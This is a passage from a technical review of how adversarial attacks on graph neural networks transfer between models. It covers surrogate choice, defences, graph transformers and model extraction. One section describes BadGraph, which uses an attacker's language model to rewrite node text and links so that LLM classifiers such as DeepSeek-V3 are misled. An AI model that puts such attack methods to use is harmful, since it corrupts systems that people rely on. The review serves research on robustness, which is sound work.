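| ProGNN | 85.6% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 92% |
| APPNP | 86.3% | 64.4% | 60.3% | 84% |
| RGCN | 85.7% | 64.4% | 59.8% | 82% |
| Soft-median | 85.0% | 73.0% | 69.5% | 77% |
| GAT | 83.5% | 69.5% | 65.0% | 76% |
| GRAND | 86.1% | 70.0% | 61.6% | 66% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 68.4% | 60.0% | 65% |
| TWIRLS | 84.2% | 76.8% | 66.9% | 43% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 42% |
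| RUNG | 84.6% | 81.3% | 71.8% | 26% |

A defended model can do well against a transferred attack because it is hard to attack or because the attacker didn't know about its defence. The soft-median model lost only 12.0 points to the transferred attack and only 15.5 to an attack tailored to it, so it is fairly hard to attack either way. GNNGuard lost only 8.3 points to the transferred attack but 20.0 to a tailored one, so most of its apparent strength came from the attacker not knowing about the defence. ProGNN and RGCN gained almost nothing from their defences even against a transferred attack, and both fell below the MLP's 65.0%.

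On Citeseer, at the same budget, the transferred attack left only TWIRLS and RUNG above the MLP's 67.7%. RUNG's accuracy barely moved: it was 74.3% on the clean graph and 74.1% after a change to 40% of the edges. A tailored attack at that budget lowered it to 65.3%. (The soft-median model's Citeseer results are best left out, because the tables for transferred and tailored attacks list almost identical numbers for it, probably through a copying error.)

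The RUNG paper also contains something close to a controlled experiment on why transfer weakens. Its models choose node representations that stay close to each node's own features while keeping linked nodes similar. A function ρ(y) sets the penalty for a difference y between two linked nodes, and its slope gives the strength with which they pull on each other. Changing ρ turns one model into another:

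| Model | Penalty ρ(y) | Pull at difference y | Pull at y = 2.4, with γ = 3 | Points lost, Cora-ML | Points lost, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | y² | 2y | 4.8 | 21.9 | 19.7 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | y | 1 | 1 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| RUNG | y − y²/(2γ), constant beyond γ | 1 − y/γ, zero beyond γ | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The losses are for the attack designed on a GCN, with 20% of the edges changed. The same altered graphs do less damage to models in which very different neighbours have less influence. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the team tuned some settings separately for each model. Still, the three models share most of their design, and the losses are in the expected order on both datasets.

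Hou and colleagues also tested attacks designed on robust models. Attacks designed on RUNG worked better against robust victims, such as the soft-median model, than against undefended or weakly defended ones. The models whose pull stays constant, which they call ℓ1-based, were most vulnerable to attacks designed on other ℓ1-based models. TWIRLS was an exception, which they attribute to its single attention layer not always reaching the ℓ1 solution.

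A surrogate that is hard to attack is therefore not always a better surrogate. The results suggest that the edges that mislead RUNG are of a different kind and won't necessarily mislead other models. Edges added in a direct attack on RUNG tend to join nodes with small differences, because RUNG ignores edges between nodes that differ more. Such edges get past the defence but have only a weak effect on an ordinary GCN.

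### Classifiers of whole graphs

In graph classification, a model mixes features along the edges and then pools all the nodes into one vector. A surrogate and a victim can therefore differ in how they pool as well as in how they mix. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studied this case with CAMA, a family of attacks that first find the nodes that matter most to a prediction.

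With sum pooling and one final linear layer, the score for class c is

z_c = Σᵥ w_c · hᵥ + b_c

where hᵥ is node v's vector after the last GNN layer, and w_c and b_c are the class's weights and constant. Each node contributes one term to the sum, so the attacker can rank the nodes by their contributions. The strongest version, CAMA-subgraph, keeps the top half of the nodes and learns which edges among them to flip. The budget is 10% of each graph's edges, or two bonds in an average MUTAG molecule, which has about 20.

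Wang and colleagues used a five-layer GCN as the surrogate for their transfer tests. The victims included GIN, which sums the features of each node's neighbours without normalising them; IGNN, which is built to capture relationships between distant nodes; and g-U-Nets, which repeatedly discards the nodes it scores lowest. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the CAMA-subgraph attack and to random edge changes of the same size.

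| Dataset | Victim | Random | Designed on a GCN | Designed on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GIN | 16.4 | 59.5 | 74.4 |
| MUTAG | IGNN | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.6 |
| MUTAG | g-U-Nets | 2.1 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 4.1 | 24.9 | 33.4 |
| PROTEINS | IGNN | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| PROTEINS | g-U-Nets | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| NCI1 | GIN | 11.0 | 25.8 | 54.4 |
| NCI1 | IGNN | 6.4 | 15.8 | 49.7 |
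| NCI1 | g-U-Nets | 4.3 | 7.5 | 23.8 |
| COX2 | GIN | 3.8 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| COX2 | IGNN | 2.1 | 12.2 | 34.9 |
| COX2 | g-U-Nets | 4.9 | 11.6 | 33.8 |

The paper concludes that CAMA transfers strongly, which fits the results for GIN better than those for IGNN and g-U-Nets. On those two models, the transferred attack usually did about a third to a half of the tailored attack's damage, and on PROTEINS it beat random changes by less than one point on both models. GIN may be so vulnerable because an extra neighbour adds its full features to an unnormalised sum, while a GCN would scale them down. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

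The results for the simpler versions, CAMA and CAMA-Grad, can't be used as evidence for structure attacks. For each version, in 11 of 12 cases, the published transfer result matches the result of an attack designed on the victim model to two decimal places. The node rankings depend on the model, so these matches are probably a copying error.

Transfer almost disappears on NCI-H23, a set of 40,353 molecules and by far the largest of the chemical datasets. No structure attack designed on the GCN lowered any victim's accuracy by more than 0.6 points, even though the attack lowered the surrogate GCN's own accuracy by 14.4 points. A PR-BCD attack designed on GIN lowered GIN's accuracy by 8.6 points, so GIN was vulnerable to changes that the attacker didn't find using the GCN. Even structure attacks tailored to g-U-Nets lowered their accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so there was hardly any effect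 that could transfer.

One possible reason is class imbalance. All four models score about 95% on the clean graphs. If about 95% of the molecules belong to one class, a model could reach that score by almost always predicting that class, and changing a few bonds would rarely alter its prediction. Accuracy would then be a poor measure of damage. The result may also depend on what the attacker changes. On the same dataset, a feature attack designed on the GCN lowered IGNN's score by 4.3 points, although it again barely affected the other two victims.

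Attacks that follow the surrogate's gradients most closely transferred worse. GradArgmax lowered GIN's accuracy on MUTAG by 43.3 points when designed on GIN, but by 12.8 when designed on the GCN. Random changes, which use no surrogate, lowered it by 16.4 points, more than the attack designed on the GCN.

### Graph transformers

Positional encodings and attention between distant nodes could both keep an attack designed on a GCN from working on a graph transformer. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested transferred attacks on a GCN and five graph transformers (Graphormer, GRIT, SAN, GPS and Polynormer). How well the attacks transferred depended on the dataset. Transfer worked well for some models, including Graphormer and GRIT, but attacks designed on GPS transferred poorly to Graphormer.

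Attacks therefore don't always transfer well between models of the same family. GPS and Graphormer are both graph transformers, but GPS usually combines attention with ordinary message passing along edges, while Graphormer builds the graph's structure into its attention scores. A surrogate GCN could in principle be more similar to GPS than Graphormer is, although the poor transfer from GPS to Graphormer doesn't show this by itself.

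*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* also reports that an attack on GRIT can be strong even if it computes no gradients through the model's positional encoding, which is based on random walks. For attacks that inject nodes, it was usually enough to account for how an added node changes the attention scores and the pooling. If the most damaging changes don't depend on the details of the encoding, they might also work on a transformer that uses another one, which would help an attacker whose surrogate differs from the target. This is conjecture, because the result comes from white-box attacks.

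### From graph networks to language models

BadGraph, a 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues, spans the most dissimilar architectures. Its targets include GNNs and two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B, which classify a node from a description of its text and links without any training on the graph. Both language models date from before 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

For each target, BadGraph uses the attacker's language model to add one link to a dissimilar node, delete one existing link, and rewrite the target's title to suit the new neighbour's class. It doesn't use a surrogate's errors to choose these changes, so it isn't a transfer attack in the usual sense. The table gives accuracy on Cora. The two GNNs use features from SBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

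| Victim | Clean | Edges changed | Text changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.1% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 86.0% | 70.2% | 64.3% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 38.5% | 21.1% | 16.3% |

The full attack reduced DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by about 55 points (76.3% in relative terms), while changing only the edges reduced it by less than five points. The attack works on both GNNs and language models largely because it makes a second change in addition to altering the edges, and the language models react mainly to that second change. Its success therefore doesn't show that an edge attack designed on a GNN transfers to a language model.

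The baseline results suggest that attacks often don't transfer. Under PGD, which relies on gradients, DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.0% and Mistral-7B scored 53.3%, both higher than on the clean graph. On Cora, PGD also did less damage to every GNN than the RND baseline, whose name suggests random changes.

The text encoder also affects how well an attack works, even when the architecture stays the same. On OGBN-Arxiv, a larger citation network, PGD lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by 5.5 points when the features were weighted word counts, but by only 1.0 point with TAPE features, which a language model helps produce from the text. A model that can classify most papers from their text presumably relies less on the links, so false links affect it less.

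The attacker's choice of language model made little difference. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell to 16.3% when DeepSeek-V3 had designed the changes, 17.0% when a LLaMA model had, and 19.3% when Qwen-Plus had. The changes may work across models simply because BadGraph tells the attacker's model to write a title that fits another class. A person reading the new title might also choose that class, in which case the victim's new answer is reasonable given the altered data.

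### Why do attacks transfer?

Many architectures mix information from neighbouring nodes, so a false neighbour that distorts the mixing in one can also distort it in another. The results on Cora-ML fit this explanation. An attack designed against a GCN did 95% as much damage to another GCN as an attack tailored to that model. The equivalent figure was 84% for APPNP, which mixes similarly but over more steps, and 26% for RUNG, which mixes very differently. The series of models from APPNP to RUNG is stronger evidence because its models differ mostly in one part.

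Shared feature mixing can't be the only reason attacks transfer, because Nettack also harmed DeepWalk, which never mixes features. Like a GNN, however, DeepWalk treats linked nodes as probably similar.

An edge between nodes with different features or classes misleads any model that relies on linked nodes being similar. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) found that an evasion attack on 20% of the edges lowered both the similarity of linked nodes' features and homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. The paper's defence, GTrans, adjusts the test graph before a trained GCN classifies its nodes. It removed 77% of the adversarial edges, but also 30% of the genuine ones.

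This explanation has the best experimental support, because researchers have tested it by changing both the victim model and the attack. In the RUNG experiments, reducing the influence of dissimilar neighbours in the victim model weakened transferred attacks. Wang and colleagues instead limited which edges the CAMA attack could add to MUTAG molecules. Adding edges only between less similar nodes lowered accuracy to between 66.6% and 67.7%, compared with 71.4% when the attack could link any pair. This was a white-box test on one small dataset, so it shows that such edges do more damage to the attacked model, but not that they transfer better.

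Attacks designed on RUNG also fit this pattern. They can't rely on linking very dissimilar nodes, and they are much less effective against ordinary GNNs. But dissimilarity doesn't fully predict damage, since DICE also links nodes of different classes and usually does less harm than Metattack.

Adversarial edges have other properties in common, but these may explain little about transfer. Wu and colleagues found that Metattack's edges had about five times the betweenness centrality of the original edges, so many more shortest paths run through the nodes they join. For randomly changed edges, the ratio was about two and a half. Part of the pattern therefore seems to come from adding shortcuts of any kind.

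**Similar decision boundaries.** Attacks may also transfer because two models separate the classes in nearly the same places, so pushing a node across one boundary would push it across the other. This would explain the transfers among ℓ1-based models, but those models also aggregate neighbours in similar ways, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Wu and colleagues measured a model's decision surface, which records how clearly the model separates its predictions for different classes. On Cora under Metattack, APPNP separated the classes most clearly. This may help explain why APPNP is hard to attack, since a larger margin takes a larger perturbation to overcome. But the measure describes one model at a time and doesn't show whether a surrogate's boundary lies near a victim's, so for graphs this explanation remains a conjecture. A direct test would compare pairs of models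 that mix neighbours in the same way but whose predictions differ on different nodes.

**Damage to the training data.** A poisoning attack can harm many architectures without finding a weakness they share, because they all learn from the same bad graph. In Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swapping experiment, the weights a GCN learned on a graph poisoned by Metattack performed badly even on the clean graph. This supports the explanation for GCNs, but they didn't repeat the swap for other architectures. The matrix by Wu and colleagues also uses Metattack, so some of its transfer may reflect bad training data more than similarity between the models.

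Hou and colleagues also ran PGD as a tailored poisoning attack, and training on the altered edges added little damage. With 20% of Cora-ML's edges changed, a GCN's accuracy was 60.7% under poisoning and 60.9% under evasion. On Citeseer, the figures were 51.0% and 53.0%. Most of PGD's damage here therefore probably comes from the false edges present when the model makes its predictions. In a poisoning test on NCI1, Wang and colleagues retrained GIN on graphs altered with a GCN surrogate and found that CAMA still transferred well, while GradArgmax and PGD transferred less reliably. The harm from poisoned training data therefore depends on both the victim model and the changes the attack makes.

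## What makes a surrogate's attacks transfer better?

Some of the changes that harm a surrogate exploit weaknesses that the victim shares, while others exploit features particular to the surrogate, such as its initial weights or its wrong guesses about unlabelled nodes. Researchers have tried to stop attacks from exploiting these features by training the surrogate differently, moving its weights or updating its guesses. These steps usually make transferred attacks stronger, but mostly lower the victim's accuracy by less than three additional points. Better loss functions and search methods have produced larger gains. An attacker who can query the victim can instead train a surrogate to copy it. Two recent studies of such copies measure how often they agree with the victim, but not how well attacks designed on them transfer.

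### How an attack fits one surrogate

An edge flip's effect on the surrogate is partly the effect it would have on most similar models and partly peculiar to that surrogate. Suppose flip A would lower a typical model's margin by 0.5 and the surrogate's by 0.8, while flip B would lower a typical model's margin by 0.7 and the surrogate's by 0.6. The attacker picks A because it lowers the surrogate's margin more, although B would probably do more damage to the victim. An attack on Cora chooses the flip that most lowers the surrogate's margin from about 3.7 million node pairs, so it tends to pick flips that happen to affect the surrogate more than they would a typical model.

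If the surrogate gives a node the wrong pseudo-label, an attack that pushes the node away from that label may push it into the correct class.

### Preserving distances on the graph

*Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) attributes poor transfer partly to training the surrogate for classification, which pulls the nodes of each class together and ignores how they were arranged on the graph. A node that is close to class B on the graph may therefore end up close to class C in one surrogate's embeddings. An attack that follows this surrogate's gradient then tends to push the node towards C, which may not work on a model that has learned a different arrangement.

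Their method, SRLIM, gives the surrogate a second aim in training. It measures the distance between two nodes along the shortest path that joins them, where the length of each link depends on how similar the linked nodes' features are. It converts this distance to a similarity s between 0 and 1, and computes a matching similarity s′ from the surrogate's embeddings. The training loss is then

L = classification loss + λ Σ [s log(s/s′) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − s′))]

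where λ sets the weight of the second aim. The bracket is zero when the two similarities match. For a pair with s = 0.9, it is 0.04 if s′ is 0.8 and 0.37 if s′ is 0.5. To save time, SRLIM compares only pairs within small batches of nodes, and it reshuffles the batches after each pass through the data.

In plots of the embeddings, two ordinary GCNs with different initial weights arranged the nodes differently, while two SRLIM surrogates arranged them in much the same way. This suggests that the extra term removes some of the randomness, although the plots show only one pair of each model.

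The attacks all used a GCN as the surrogate and poisoned three citation networks. The table shows the victim's error after each attack changed 5% of the edges. Metattack here is the version with pseudo-labels. EpoAtk is an earlier attack that generates several candidate changes and evaluates them before choosing, because gradients can be misleading.

| Dataset | Victim | Clean graph | Metattack | EpoAtk | SRLIM |
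|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GCN | 32.2% | 38.5% | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| Citeseer | ChebNet | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| Cora | GCN | 18.9% | 26.8% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| Cora | ChebNet | 20.6% | 24.3% | 24.0% | 25.1% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 17.7% | 21.9% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| Cora-ML | ChebNet | 18.2% | 21.2% | 19.5% | 19.6% |

All the attacks did less damage to ChebNet than to the GCN, usually much less. On Cora-ML, SRLIM raised the GCN's error by 11.7 points and ChebNet's by 1.4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the GCN test lies between white-box and gray-box access, because the attacker knows details such as the width of the victim's layers.

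SRLIM uses the same search as EpoAtk, so the difference between their results shows the effect of SRLIM's new surrogate. Averaged over the three datasets and budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%, the new surrogate raised the GCN's error by 1.0 point and ChebNet's by 0.4 points.

EpoAtk's search had a larger effect, but only on the GCN. On average, EpoAtk beat Metattack by 3.0 points on the GCN and did 0.3 points worse on ChebNet, so its search seems to have found flips that suit GCNs in particular. SRLIM's surrogate did little more than offset the deficit on ChebNet, where SRLIM and Metattack were level on average and Metattack did better in three of the nine settings.

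### Moving the surrogate's weights

R-NIA, from Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, changes the surrogate after training. The attack injects new nodes into the graph. Before designing them, it looks for nearby weights that make the surrogate as bad as possible at its own training task:

Θ̃ = argmax L_train(Θ′) over all Θ′ with ‖Θ′ − Θ‖ ≤ ρ

Here Θ is the trained weights, and ρ is the furthest they may move, which is 0.2 in the experiments. R-NIA then uses the surrogate with weights Θ̃ to design the new nodes.

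Training moves a model's weights to a minimum of the loss, and the loss around that minimum may rise steeply (a sharp minimum) or slowly (a flat one) as the weights change. Models at flat minima tend to generalise better to new data. Jain and Dutta argue by analogy that an attack generalises better to new models if the attacker first moves the surrogate out of a sharp minimum, even though this makes the surrogate worse.

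They support this with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. They trained two GCNs independently, one as the surrogate and one as the victim. The small eigenvalues had similar distributions in both models, but the large ones, which determine sharpness, did not. Small or moderate changes to the surrogate's weights made the two distributions more alike. Changes that were too large damaged the surrogate and weakened the attack.

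The eigenvalues are indirect evidence because they describe how steep the loss is but not where its minimum lies. Two models could have the same eigenvalues and still react differently to the same injected node.

The accuracy results are a more direct test of the idea. Jain and Dutta ran two versions of the attack, each with and without the weight change. One version maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The other adds a direction term, which rewards moving the model's output away from its random starting point early in the search. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the victim lost when the attacker changed the weights.

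| Surrogate → victim | Margin loss, Cora | Margin loss, Citeseer | With direction term, Cora | With direction term, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN → GCN | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| GAT → GAT | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| GCN → GAT | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| GAT → GCN | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Moving the weights helped in all 16 cases. The average gain was 0.8 points when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture and 1.8 points when their architectures differed. The larger gain across architectures is consistent with the change making the attack depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

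It still accounts for only a small part of R-NIA's strength. With a GCN as both surrogate and victim, the victim's accuracy on Cora was 33.2% under PGD and 17.0% under R-NIA. The direction term alone lowered accuracy from 32.7% to 21.0%.

R-NIA's lead also depends on how many nodes the attacks can inject. On Aminer, a much larger citation network, the attacks designed on a GCN and tested on GAT differed by only 0.3 points with 200 injected nodes. With 5,000 nodes, R-NIA lowered accuracy by 11.5 points more than PGD.

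### Updating the pseudo-labels

Metattack predicts the classes of the unlabelled nodes only once, on the clean graph. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, object that a single predicted class leaves out the surrogate's confidence, and that the predictions become outdated as the attack changes the graph.

Their attack, MetaDist, uses two surrogates. The "teacher" starts from the clean graph and gives each unlabelled node a probability for every class. The "student" trains on the altered graph. MetaDist looks for flips that drive their predictions apart, as measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

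D(Q‖P) = Σ q_c log(q_c/p_c)

where p_c and q_c are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class c. The attack averages this sum over the unlabelled nodes.

The choice of divergence affects where the attack uses its budget. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.95. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how strongly three losses push on the student's scores for that node. GraD is an earlier attack that replaces Metattack's cross-entropy with a loss based on the raw probability.

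| Student's probability for the teacher's class | Cross-entropy | GraD's loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Cross-entropy pushes hardest on nodes that are already misclassified, a fault that Geisler and colleagues also found in other attacks. Reverse KL and GraD's loss concentrate on undecided nodes. Peng and Xu also report that reverse KL's gradients are more than ten times as large as GraD's. Gradient size alone can't explain an advantage, because the attack makes the highest-rated flip, and multiplying every rating by ten leaves the order unchanged. But the two losses also rank nodes differently. In the table, GraD's loss pushes equally hard at 0.95 and 0.05, while reverse KL pushes only at 0.05.

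Retraining the teacher on each altered graph would make it match the student, leaving no difference to maximise. If its weights never changed, its predictions on a heavily altered graph would become unreliable. MetaDist therefore updates the teacher by one small step per flip, using the gradient from the end of the student's training, and then computes new probabilities on the current graph.

The experiments used a GCN surrogate and changed 5% of the edges. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained victims. The "±" figures are standard deviations over ten training runs of the victim. The "best earlier attack" is whichever of nine designed attacks lowered accuracy the most in that row.

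| Dataset | Victim | Clean graph | Random changes | Best earlier attack | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 82.8% | 81.8% | 69.5 ± 0.7% | 67.2 ± 1.2% |
| Cora | GAT | 84.4% | 83.1% | 79.6 ± 0.4% | 78.6 ± 0.6% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 72.1% | 71.7% | 60.5 ± 0.8% | 57.6 ± 0.7% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 73.3% | 72.0% | 67.9 ± 1.0% | 66.6 ± 1.1% |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 95.2% | 91.7% | 74.0 ± 0.6% | 68.1 ± 0.2% |
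| PolBlogs | GAT | 95.4% | 93.3% | 82.5 ± 1.3% | 75.6 ± 1.5% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 85.6% | 84.9% | 75.4 ± 0.7% | 73.8 ± 0.4% |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 85.6% | 84.2% | 76.9 ± 0.5% | 76.8 ± 0.5% |

Against GAT, MetaDist has a clear lead on PolBlogs and no lead on Cora-ML. Its leads on Cora and Citeseer are 1.0 and 1.3 points, not much more than the variation between single runs. On Citeseer, Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy by almost four points but harmed GAT less than random changes did, leaving it 73.1% accurate.

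Most of MetaDist's strength comes from its loss. When Peng and Xu replaced reverse KL with ordinary KL and kept the updated soft labels, accuracy under attack rose by 4.8 to 9.8 points, leaving the attack only 0.3 to 2.6 points ahead of Metattack. When they kept reverse KL but fixed the teacher, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 4.4 points. The smallest of these differences, on Cora, is within the spread between runs.

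They argue that the changing teacher also helps attacks transfer, because the altered graph has to work against a series of models. The tests that remove one component at a time used only GCN victims, so they don't show whether updating the teacher helps against other architectures.

MetaDist also causes errors with higher confidence. The GCN's wrong predictions mostly had confidence between 0.4 and 0.7 under GraD, but clustered near 1 under MetaDist. Errors far from the decision boundary might transfer to other models more often, which would help to explain the large effect on GAT in PolBlogs, but the paper doesn't test this.

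### Using several surrogates

An attacker could also rate each flip on several surrogates and average the ratings. If the surrogates' accidental errors are independent, averaging over M surrogates divides their typical size by √M, so four surrogates would halve it. Averaging can't remove errors that all the surrogates share. Four GCNs would still favour flips that work especially well against GCNs, as EpoAtk's search appears to do, so a mixture of architectures would probably work better against an unknown victim.

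Some existing attacks use parts of this idea. Ma and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 GCNs to choose which features to alter. AtkSE, one of the attacks in the MetaDist comparison, stabilises its gradients with what Peng and Xu call momentum ensembling. It did more damage than Metattack in six of eight settings but less on Cora, where it lowered GAT's accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 for random changes. These figures don't isolate the effect of ensembling, because AtkSE may differ from Metattack in other ways. Both attacks also used GCN surrogates, so the figures don't measure the effect of mixing architectures.

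### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Liu and colleagues report averages over 20 runs, excluding the highest and lowest, but give no spread. They call even a 0.1-point improvement on ChebNet significant without reporting a test. The MetaDist experiments give a rough idea of the noise: under the earlier gradient attacks on the same three datasets, the GCN's accuracy typically varied by about half a point between training runs. If SRLIM's victim models varied as much, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.17 points. SRLIM's average gain of 1.0 point on GCNs would then be larger than the noise, but its gains of 0 to 0.2 points on ChebNet in Cora-ML would not.

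The main results for R-NIA also don't include a measure of spread. An improvement in all 16 comparisons is unlikely to be luck, but each gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence on its own.

Even MetaDist's spread probably leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it comes only from retraining the victim. A surrogate trained with a different seed could produce a different altered graph, and Katzir and Elovici found that the surrogate's seed matters a lot for image classifiers.

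All three papers compare attacks at equal budgets, but their victims are not very different from their surrogates. ChebNet and GAT, for example, also combine the features of linked nodes. Peng and Xu also attacked three models with defences, and MetaDist did the most damage to all of them on both Cora and PolBlogs. Two of these, RGCN and ProGNN, lost nearly as much accuracy as an ordinary GCN in the transfer tests by Hou and colleagues. On the third, SimPGCN, which aims to preserve the similarity between nodes, MetaDist's lead on Cora was 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Jain and Dutta report gains over PGD on adversarially trained models and on a non-local GCN, but these results are for R-NIA as a whole. None of the three papers tests a graph transformer or a model like RUNG, which ignores very dissimilar neighbours.

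### Copying the victim through queries

An attacker who can query the victim can train the surrogate on its answers, a process called model extraction or model stealing. The attacker chooses nodes or subgraphs to submit, records the labels or scores that come back, and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. The usual measure of success is fidelity:

fidelity = nodes given the same class by surrogate and victim / all nodes tested

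Agreement between the surrogate and the victim differs from accuracy. If both models classify 80 of 100 nodes correctly, they may agree on all 100 nodes or on as few as 60, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a thief, who wants a model that does the task well, from an attacker doing reconnaissance, who wants one that reproduces the victim's behaviour, including its mistakes, for use in later attacks.

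Extraction can take few queries. Podhajski and colleagues split the surrogate into an encoder, which turns nodes into embeddings, and a final classifier. They either train the encoder on unlabelled data or leave its weights random, neither of which uses queries. They then group the embeddings into as many clusters as the query limit allows, query one node from each and train the classifier on the victim's outputs. With 100 queries, they built a surrogate of a GraphSAGE model that was 91% accurate on Physics, a network of co-authors. An earlier method needed about 5,000 queries and the victim's embeddings to do as well.

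*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 extraction attacks on ten graphs. At medium query budgets, the best attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs but reached only about 77% on RomanEmpire, where linked nodes often belong to different classes. More queries didn't always help. On Computers, a network of products bought together, one simple attack rose from 67% fidelity at a tenth of the largest budget to 81% at the full budget, while AdvMEA fell from 26% to 23%. Zhao and colleagues also found that a mismatch between the surrogate's and the target's architectures lowers fidelity but doesn't prevent extraction.

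*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) studies a more restricted attacker, who can query only 5% of the nodes, receives only labels, and doesn't know the victim's architecture. Each query can include links only between the chosen nodes. A Cora paper with four links would have an 81% chance of losing all of them, so in most queries on Cora the victim would be classifying a paper with no neighbours.

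Dagger's surrogate resembles APPNP, whose first step uses only a node's own features, so it doesn't depend on the missing links. To make up for the lack of scores, Dagger also trains the surrogate on mixtures of the embeddings of nodes with different labels. It then retrains the final classifier with equal numbers of examples from each class. Dagger often had higher fidelity than attacks that made more queries. When copying a GAT on the Computers dataset, for example, it reached 72.8% with 687 queries, while an older attack reached 54.7% with 8,401.

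Song and colleagues also measured boundary fidelity, which counts only nodes where the victim's two highest class probabilities differ by less than 0.2. The ranges below cover four victim architectures.

| Graph | Queries | Fidelity | Boundary fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 135 | 74–76% | 33–42% |
| Computers | 687 | 73–89% | 31–60% |
| PubMed | 985 | 92–94% | 55–62% |
| Physics | 1,724 | 95–98% | 52–59% |

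On the Physics dataset, a surrogate can match the victim's predictions on more than 95% of all nodes but on little more than half of those near the decision boundary, where small attacks are most likely to succeed.

Attackers learn much more from victims that return embeddings. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, copied GraphCLIP, a model pretrained to match graphs with text descriptions, by training a surrogate to reproduce its embeddings. Across seven datasets, the surrogate's accuracy averaged 0.15 percentage points below the original's, and training it took 0.07% of the original training time.

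### Does a closer copy give a better attack?

Neither GraphIP-Bench nor Dagger shows what makes a surrogate's attacks transfer better. In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues measure fidelity, accuracy, cost and whether an owner can recognise a stolen model. In Dagger, Song and colleagues name transferred attacks as a motive for extraction and suggest that high boundary fidelity would help with them, but they don't test attacks designed on the surrogate against the victim.

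High fidelity doesn't guarantee a useful surrogate, because two models can make the same predictions in different ways. If most nodes' features reveal their classes, an MLP trained on the victim's labels may agree with the victim on almost every node. But the MLP ignores links, so flipping an edge never changes its predictions, and it can't guide an edge attack. Dagger's attacker may face a milder form of this problem on sparse graphs, since labels for nodes without neighbours reveal little about how the victim uses links.

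The watermark tests in GraphIP-Bench show that a surrogate's agreement with its target on ordinary inputs can be a poor guide to its agreement on special ones. A watermark is a secret response that the owner builds into a model, for example to inputs that contain a particular pattern. With one type of watermark on Computers, the extracted surrogates had a median fidelity of 84%, but none reproduced the watermark. With another, fidelity was lower, at 71%, yet the surrogates gave the secret response 59% of the time. These results don't show that edge attacks would fail to transfer, because a planted response is different from a natural weakness to false neighbours.

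Boundary fidelity is probably a better guide for an attacker than fidelity, and the two can rank surrogates differently. When the victim was a GCN on Cora, Dagger had a fidelity of 73.7% and a boundary fidelity of 32.9%. The older attack, which used about five times as many queries, scored 64.3% and 37.6%. Even boundary fidelity is measured only on the clean graph, so it doesn't show whether the two models respond to the same edge flips.

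R-NIA's attacks transferred better after the attacker had made the surrogate slightly worse at its training task, which is another reason to doubt that the closest fit is always best. To find out how much fidelity matters, researchers could extract several surrogates of one victim using different numbers of queries, run the same attack on each at the same edge budget, and check whether attacks made on higher-fidelity surrogates do more damage to the victim.

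## How is transfer across domains separated from transfer across models?

An attack designed on Cora with a GCN may fail on a social network classified by a graph transformer because the model differs, the graph differs, or both. Researchers have to change one factor and hold the other fixed to tell which is responsible. This is hard with ordinary GNNs because a model trained on one graph usually can't run on another. Graph foundation models make it possible because they accept many graphs without retraining. The first results suggest that a change designed on one citation network can sometimes harm the same model's predictions on another citation network, but does little harm on social networks.

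### Changing one factor at a time

The basic design has four cells:

| | Same graph domain | Different graph domain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Baseline | Cross-domain transfer |
| Different model | Cross-model transfer | Both changed |

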